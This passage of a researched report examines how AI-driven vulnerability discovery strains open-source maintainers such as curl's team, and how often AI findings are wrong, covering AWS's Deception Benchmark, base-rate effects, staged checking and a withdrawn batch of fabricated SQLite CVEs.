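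After confirming a vulnerability, the curl team also writes a fix, finds out when the mistake entered the code, and writes a public advisory. Stenberg wrote in May that he was spending almost all his days on this work, and that his wife had for the first time raised concerns about his hours. At October's rate of ten reports a day, assessing each one for even three hours would take 30 hours daily, more than half the working time of seven full-time people.

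Other projects are under similar pressure. The OpenSSL team, whose software provides encryption for much of the internet, told Infosecurity Magazine in August that messages to its security inbox had risen from about nine a month to about 70. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May that the kernel's security mailing list had become almost unmanageable because so many people were finding the same flaws with the same tools.

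A Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers gives a broader picture of maintainers' workload, although it covers proposed code changes, not vulnerability reports. Respondents running projects with more than 50 contributors estimated that nearly a third of the changes they received were low-quality or AI-generated, compared with about a quarter across all projects (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). On the large projects, burnout was the top concern about AI-assisted work. These are respondents' impressions, and "low-quality or AI-generated" combines bad changes with changes that may be good. But the same people often review code changes and assess vulnerability reports, so the two tasks compete for their time.

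### Between a fix and its users

When curl's maintainers fix a vulnerability, they usually hold the details until the next release. Version 8.22.0 came out at the beginning of September 2026, 70 days after its predecessor. The team can move faster for serious flaws, and it brought the following release forward to 14 October because of one high-severity vulnerability, the first in curl since 2023. That release was also due to fix 21 less serious vulnerabilities.

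Users then have to install the new version. In ENISA's survey, 45% of IT service providers took more than three months to apply critical patches. Zorz points out that these providers run systems for other organisations, so their delays also expose their customers. If someone reports a minor curl flaw just after a release, the next release could be 70 days away, and such a provider could take another three months to install it, more than five months in all. ENISA asked about critical patches, so minor ones may well take longer.

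Some users can't install the fix themselves. Stenberg describes a 2026 meeting with a large American power infrastructure company that had found a vulnerable copy of curl's library on its Windows computers and wanted help replacing it. He couldn't help, because thousands of Windows programs include their own copies and only the maker of each program can safely update its copy. The company first had to work out which program the file belonged to.

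Organisations also have more vulnerabilities to keep track of. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google's threat researchers counted 5,045 new CVEs in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. Much of the increase may come from AI, but CVE records have no standard label for AI discoveries, so nobody can say exactly how much.

Attackers use very few of these flaws. Google's researchers saw attacks on 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in the first eight months of 2026. The security company VulnCheck confirmed attacks on 14 of 1,061 AI-discovered vulnerabilities (1.3%) in the first half of the year, which was about the same as its rate for all vulnerabilities. Its researcher Patrick Garrity combined his own record of flaws from Anthropic's Project Glasswing with data from a Berkeley research group, as Poireault (2026) explains in *Just 1%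 of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*. Google and VulnCheck keep separate records of attacks, so the gap between 0.23% and 1.3% doesn't mean that attackers prefer flaws found by AI.

Both shares could still rise, since attackers sometimes take months to use a published flaw. But if all 84 confirmed issues in the EU review were vulnerabilities, attackers would use about one of them at VulnCheck's rate, and maintainers can't know in advance which one.

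### Whether more reports make software safer

Despite his complaints, Stenberg thinks finding the flaws is good. "Every reported problem implies a fixed issue", he wrote in May, and he notes in his slides that the bugs were already there. An attacker with a similar model could find them too. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he rejects ignoring AI-written reports because users would remain exposed to real vulnerabilities, whatever anyone thinks of the technology that found them. Garrity expects AI models, for now, to help people strengthening software more than those attacking it.

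The opposing worry is that reports pile up before anyone acts on them. If a team can handle seven reports a week but receives ten, its queue grows by about 150 a year, even if every report is correct. A serious flaw can sit in that queue behind dozens of trivial ones. Stenberg warned in April that attackers could use the same tools to find these flaws before projects had time to fix them.

Publishing fixes more often also gives attackers more to study. Google's researchers recorded attacks on 141 vulnerabilities between January and August 2026, more than the 127 in all of 2025. They suggested that attackers may be using AI to turn published fixes into working attacks. In one case, an AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and attackers used it within four days of its disclosure. The number of attacks can grow even if only a tiny share of vulnerabilities is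 attacked.

The severity of the flaws also matters. At curl, AI has mostly found minor problems. Google found that half of the vulnerabilities it could link to AI let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of the others. Its researchers think this is largely because AI search programmes concentrate on sensitive software. A report of a flaw that serious is worth a day of a maintainer's time, even if several minor fixes have to wait.

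So far, curl supports the optimistic view, because its team has kept confirming and fixing vulnerabilities in record numbers, and users who update get safer software. But curl has full-time developers, funded by support customers, and they have still struggled. A project run by one volunteer in the evenings is much more likely to end up with a long list of known, unfixed flaws. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Infosecurity Magazine that he estimated 16% to 40% of open-source projects have been abandoned or retired but remain in use. Those projects may have nobody to read a correct report.

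### What would reduce the load

Torvalds wants people who find bugs with AI to also write patches, Help Net Security reported in *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. Akrites, a Linux Foundation project that brings AI-assisted reports together before passing them to maintainers, requires them to. In curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the team asks people to report minor issues in public "or even better as a pull-request". Many of the OSS Scanner reports came with suggested patches.

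Including a patch with a report saves maintainers only the shorter part of the job, since Stenberg's slides describe the fix as usually quick once the team has confirmed a problem. Maintainers still have to decide whether the problem is real and whether the patch is right. AI-written patches can also add work. By October, curl was getting so many AI-assisted code changes, some from people who didn't seem to understand what they were submitting, that it limited each contributor to two open proposals at a time.

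Evidence that speeds up assessment should save more time. GitHub now requires people who report flaws in its own products to check AI findings before submitting them and to include a working demonstration of the harm. Merging duplicate reports before they reach maintainers would also help. Robinson, Akrites' chief technology officer, estimated that about 30% of the thousands of reports Akrites received in its first two months were duplicates. If that is typical, merging them would save nearly a third of the assessments.

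Since 26 October, the curl team has also asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities publicly on GitHub, and only the more serious ones privately. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg wrote that the team could quickly tell that over 90% of recent submissions were below high severity. Anyone can now help assess those reports or write the fixes, and people looking for vulnerabilities can see what others have already found. However, attackers can also read about minor flaws before they are fixed, and the team will occasionally misjudge a serious flaw as minor.

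Several companies are putting money into repairs, but not always for everyone's benefit. IBM and Red Hat have announced $5 billion and 20,000 engineers for Lightwell, which supplies repaired versions of open-source software to its customers. Members of Athena, a coalition led by Chainguard, can get privately repaired versions before a flaw becomes public. Akrites is closer to what maintainers need, because each member company must lend it one to ten engineers and its fixes go back to the original projects. Most of these efforts were only a few months old when Infosecurity Magazine wrote about them. Garrity thought announcing such a project was much easier than handling disclosures at scale.

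In May, Stenberg asked companies that use curl commercially to buy support contracts, so that the project could pay more developers to share the work. The July pause gave them another reason to buy, because paying customers kept their support while the team refused vulnerability reports from everyone else. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), he reported that the month had done the maintainers a great deal of good but that no new customers had signed up.

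## Tests and records that show AI findings being wrong

The false reports that curl received described functions and crashes that didn't exist. AI models also make the subtler mistake of flagging real code that looks dangerous but is safe. In September 2026 AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, published a test of this mistake. Most of the models flagged more than 80% of the safe code when asked directly whether it was vulnerable. This result is compatible with the 95% confirmation rate in the EU review, though the two may seem to conflict.

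### AWS's Deception Benchmark

AWS's *The state of AI for security* introduces the Deception Benchmark, a set of 14,822 code samples in 16 programming languages. Of these, 9,695 count towards a model's score, and AWS includes the other 5,127 to make the test harder to game. About half the samples are vulnerable. The rest contain a pattern that is usually dangerous, along with something that makes it harmless. For example, a program may put an untrusted user's text into a database query but stop the database from treating the text as a command.

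*AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes two kinds of scored sample. In 6,988 samples, a small code change separates the vulnerable version from the safe one. In the other 2,707, the code is the same, and whether it is vulnerable depends on its environment, such as a network rule that blocks the attack. Models did worse on the second kind, often failing to account for the rule that made the code safe.

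AWS tested 12 models from five companies with two prompts. The direct prompt required a verdict, while the other, which AWS calls proof-of-exploit prompting, required evidence that an attack would work. The table gives the results for six of the models. The false-positive rate here is the share of safe samples that a model flagged.

| Model | Detection rate, direct | False-positive rate, direct | Detection rate, proof of exploit | False-positive rate, proof of exploit |
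|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 94.8% | 41.5% | 83.2% | 24.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.9% | 91.3% | 93.0% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.1% | 92.5% | 76.9% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.5% | 81.0% | 66.4% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.9% | 84.2% | 55.8% | 10.2% |
| Mistral Large | 100% | 99.0% | 79.4% | 49.3% |

With the direct prompt, all 12 models found about 95% or more of the vulnerabilities, but 11 of them also flagged about 75% or more of the safe samples. Mistral Large found every vulnerability but flagged 99% of the safe samples, so its perfect detection rate is very little evidence that it can tell vulnerable samples from safe ones. The share of flags that were wrong ranged from 29% for Claude Opus 5 to 48% for the worst model.

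Asking for proof reduced the false alarms but made the models miss more. The share of safe samples that GPT-5.4 flagged fell from 81% to 10%, but its detection rate also fell, from 98.5% to 66.4%. No model kept both kinds of error below 10%, which AWS considers the minimum standard for practical use.

The false-positive rates were measured on unusually difficult code. AWS tested its samples on leading models, made the samples harder and threw out those the models easily got right. Suppose a program has 1,000 safe functions, and only ten are as deceptive as the benchmark's. A model that flags nine of those ten and five of the other 990 has a false-positive rate of 90% on the deceptive functions and 1.4% on all 1,000.

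AWS also gave each model a single pass, with no tools and no way to explore the rest of the program. It says it didn't measure systems with several checking steps, which might do better. The post mentions GPT-6 Astra, but the newest models in its results are GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

The labels look sound. AWS removed samples from scoring when reviewers disagreed about them, and a human check of 100 random scored samples found no errors. That check can't rule out an error rate of about 3%, but that rate is far too small to explain the results.

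### Why false alarms multiply when flaws are rare

About half the benchmark's samples are vulnerable, a far higher share than in ordinary software. A smaller share of a tool's flags will therefore be right in ordinary software, sometimes much smaller, as the earlier example of a neglected and a well-kept program showed.

Suppose a tool flags 90% of flawed items and 10% of safe ones. In a set of 1,000 items, half of them flawed, it flags 450 flawed items and 50 safe ones, so 90% of its flags are right. If only 1% of the 1,000 items are flawed, it flags nine of the ten flawed items and 99 of the 990 safe ones, so only 9 of its 108 flags, or about 8%, are right.

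In general, the share of flags that are right is

db / (db + f(1 − b))

where b is the share of items that are flawed (the base rate), d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate.

Computer security researchers have known about this problem for decades. *Intrusion Detection*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, applies the same numbers to software that watches a network for attacks and concludes that about 92% of its alarms would be false. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) argues that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems. In the example above, raising the tool's detection rate from 90% to 100% would increase the share of correct flags only from 8% to 9%, while cutting its false-positive rate from 10% to 1% would increase that share to 48%. NATO has the same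 problem if it uses AI to look for attacks in its network records, where nearly all the activity is presumably innocent.

### How checking raises the rate that maintainers see

A tool whose flags are right 8% of the time can still supply reports that maintainers nearly always confirm, if someone checks the flags first. Suppose the tool scans 10,000 functions, 100 of them flawed, and each later check keeps 90% of the genuine findings and 10% of the false ones.

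| Stage | Flawed functions left | Safe functions left | Share that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| After the scan | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| After one check | 81 | 99 | 45% |
| After two checks | 73 | 10 | 88% |
| After three checks | 66 | 1 | 99% |

Maintainers would confirm 99% of the findings in the last row, but the detection rate would have fallen from 90% to 66%.

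The example assumes that the checks' mistakes are independent. If the same model looks again, it may misjudge the same deceptive code every time. AWS warns that extra passes by an AI tool won't supply knowledge the model lacks. A person who knows the software, or a test on a running copy, is more likely to catch the model's mistakes.

In *OpenAnt*, Korda and Evron (2026) report how many AI findings passed each of a series of checks on eight open-source projects. Their AI system flagged 376 pieces of code as potentially vulnerable. A second AI check kept 190, and automated tests reproduced 144 of those. If the 144 are genuine, at least about 38% of the original flags were right, as were at least about 76% of those that passed the second check. The true shares may be higher, because many of the other 46 tests were inconclusive or failed to run.

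The tests reproduced 64 of 129 flagged items in Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, but only one of 28 in OpenSSL. This fits the expectation that a larger share of findings will be wrong where real flaws are rarer, as they likely are in OpenSSL, whose security-critical code people have searched for many years. However, OpenAnt's own models did the checking, and the counts don't include maintainers' verdicts.

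### What controlled tests and field counts can measure

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of test on the same tools, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. In the controlled test, the tools searched for known vulnerabilities in older versions of real software. In the field test, they searched current projects, where nobody knew how many flaws existed. The table gives the results for software written in C and C++.

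| Tool | Known vulnerabilities found | Warnings on current projects | Warnings judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 66 of 110 (60%) | 22 | 2 (9%) |
| Claude Code | 65 of 110 (59%) | 54 | 40 (74%) |

The two agents were equally good at finding known flaws, but Claude Code raised far more false alarms on current projects. Neither test alone would have shown both facts. A buyer who saw only the field test might conclude that Codex is excellent, without learning that it missed 44 of the 110 known flaws.

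Codex was using GPT-5.4, the model that flagged 81% of AWS's safe samples when prompted directly. As an agent, it could read the surrounding code, and it issued only 22 warnings across nine projects and modules totaling millions of lines. This is good evidence that a model can do badly on the benchmark and still produce mostly correct reports, but 22 warnings are too few to estimate the rate precisely (the Wilson interval for the correct share is 72% to 97%). Codex also judged whether the warnings from all the tools, including its own, were correct. People checked 621 of these verdicts and agreed with 94%.

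Controlled tests also let researchers change one thing and measure its effect. When Li and colleagues gave Codex a list of the functions each project uses to manage memory, it found 45 of 50 known memory leaks, up from 34 without the list. In the field, a similar improvement might also come from easier code or a more careful operator.

The flaws in a controlled test may not resemble those in everyday software. NIST's *SATE VI Report* (2023), from the US standards agency, found that code-checking tools detected planted bugs at a different rate from bugs that were already there. The tools were conventional, but the result is a reason for caution about Microsoft's test, in which MDASH found all 21 planted vulnerabilities. Tests that use real, published flaws have a different problem, because a model may have been trained on descriptions of them. Korda and Evron give this as a reason to test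 on current projects. It could also mean that the 60% detection rate for Codex is too high. AWS wrote new samples to avoid the problem and keeps the answers private.

Field counts like the EU review's cover the whole process, including the people who filter the findings and the maintainers who receive them. A benchmark can't measure how long a report takes to assess or whether a maintainer thinks the flaw is worth fixing. It also has to define in advance what counts as a vulnerability, and curl's maintainers often disagreed with OSS Scanner's classifications.

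### Invented vulnerabilities with real CVE numbers

A CVE record can be much weaker evidence than a maintainer's reply to an email, even though it looks more official. In late July 2026, someone used a new GitHub repository to publish 55 descriptions of supposed vulnerabilities, many of them in SQLite, a small, widely used database that other programs include. Berger (2026) reported in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* on 30 July that the security company JFrog had found 54 of the 55 to be fabricated. The remaining one described a real bug, but its details were unverified.

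Anyone who opened the code could easily expose the inventions. One advisory cited lines 3,555 and 3,575 of a file with only 2,706 lines. Another listed a new version of SQLite as containing a fix, but the file in question had not changed between the two versions. JFrog also ran the demonstrations supplied with six of the advisories, and none caused a crash.

JFrog attributed the advisories to AI partly because a detection program flagged their text. Such programs make mistakes, so the evidence that AI wrote the advisories is weaker than the evidence that the vulnerabilities don't exist.

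Even so, MITRE, the American non-profit that issued the CVE numbers, had published some of the invented flaws. The US National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs, then listed severity scores for at least six. Three of those scores were critical and three were high, although *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) described all six as critical. Red Hat gave one of the invented flaws the maximum score of 10, then lowered it to 7.6, which is still high. According to *« Aucun risque pour la sécurité »* (Baba Aissa, 2026), the Dutch cybersecurity centre also passed on a warning.

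None of these bodies had found the flaw independently. Coopersmith (2026), in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, explains that most organisations issuing CVEs for other people's software work on "the honor system". They trust the sender to have checked the claim, often because they lack the money or equipment to do so. Berger adds that no later step requires a working demonstration. A CVE repeated by several agencies may therefore have no more evidence behind it than the original claim.

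SQLite's creator, Richard Hipp, learned of the CVEs from security analysts who emailed him. In *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (Hipp, 2026), he wrote on 29 July that a random sample contained no valid ones, and later that MITRE had never contacted the developers. He also passed on word that the software company SUSE had run many of the CVEs through Claude and that it classed them as fabricated, which suggests that AI models can help catch false reports as well as write them.

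MITRE withdrew the whole batch on 31 July. A count of AI discoveries by CVE made a day earlier could have included dozens of vulnerabilities that didn't exist. A count of maintainers' confirmations would have left them out, because a maintainer who looked for the missing lines would have rejected the report. Before the withdrawal, organisations that automatically prioritise high scores could have wasted time on these entries. Berger warns that an AI agent assigned to repair a nonexistent flaw might change working code.

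CVEs are still useful despite one bad batch. The 54 invented CVEs equal about 0.5% of the 10,740 that Google's researchers counted for August, so hoaxes on this scale can't explain the year's increase. Maintainers have also confirmed many CVEs. For instance, MikroTik fixed all six RouterOS flaws. The curl team issues its own CVE numbers, as Stenberg (2026) explains in *a CVE dispute*, so each curl CVE means that the team accepted the problem.

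SQLite could apply for the same authority, and a forum user sent Hipp the instructions. "Yikes, that's a lot of process", he replied.
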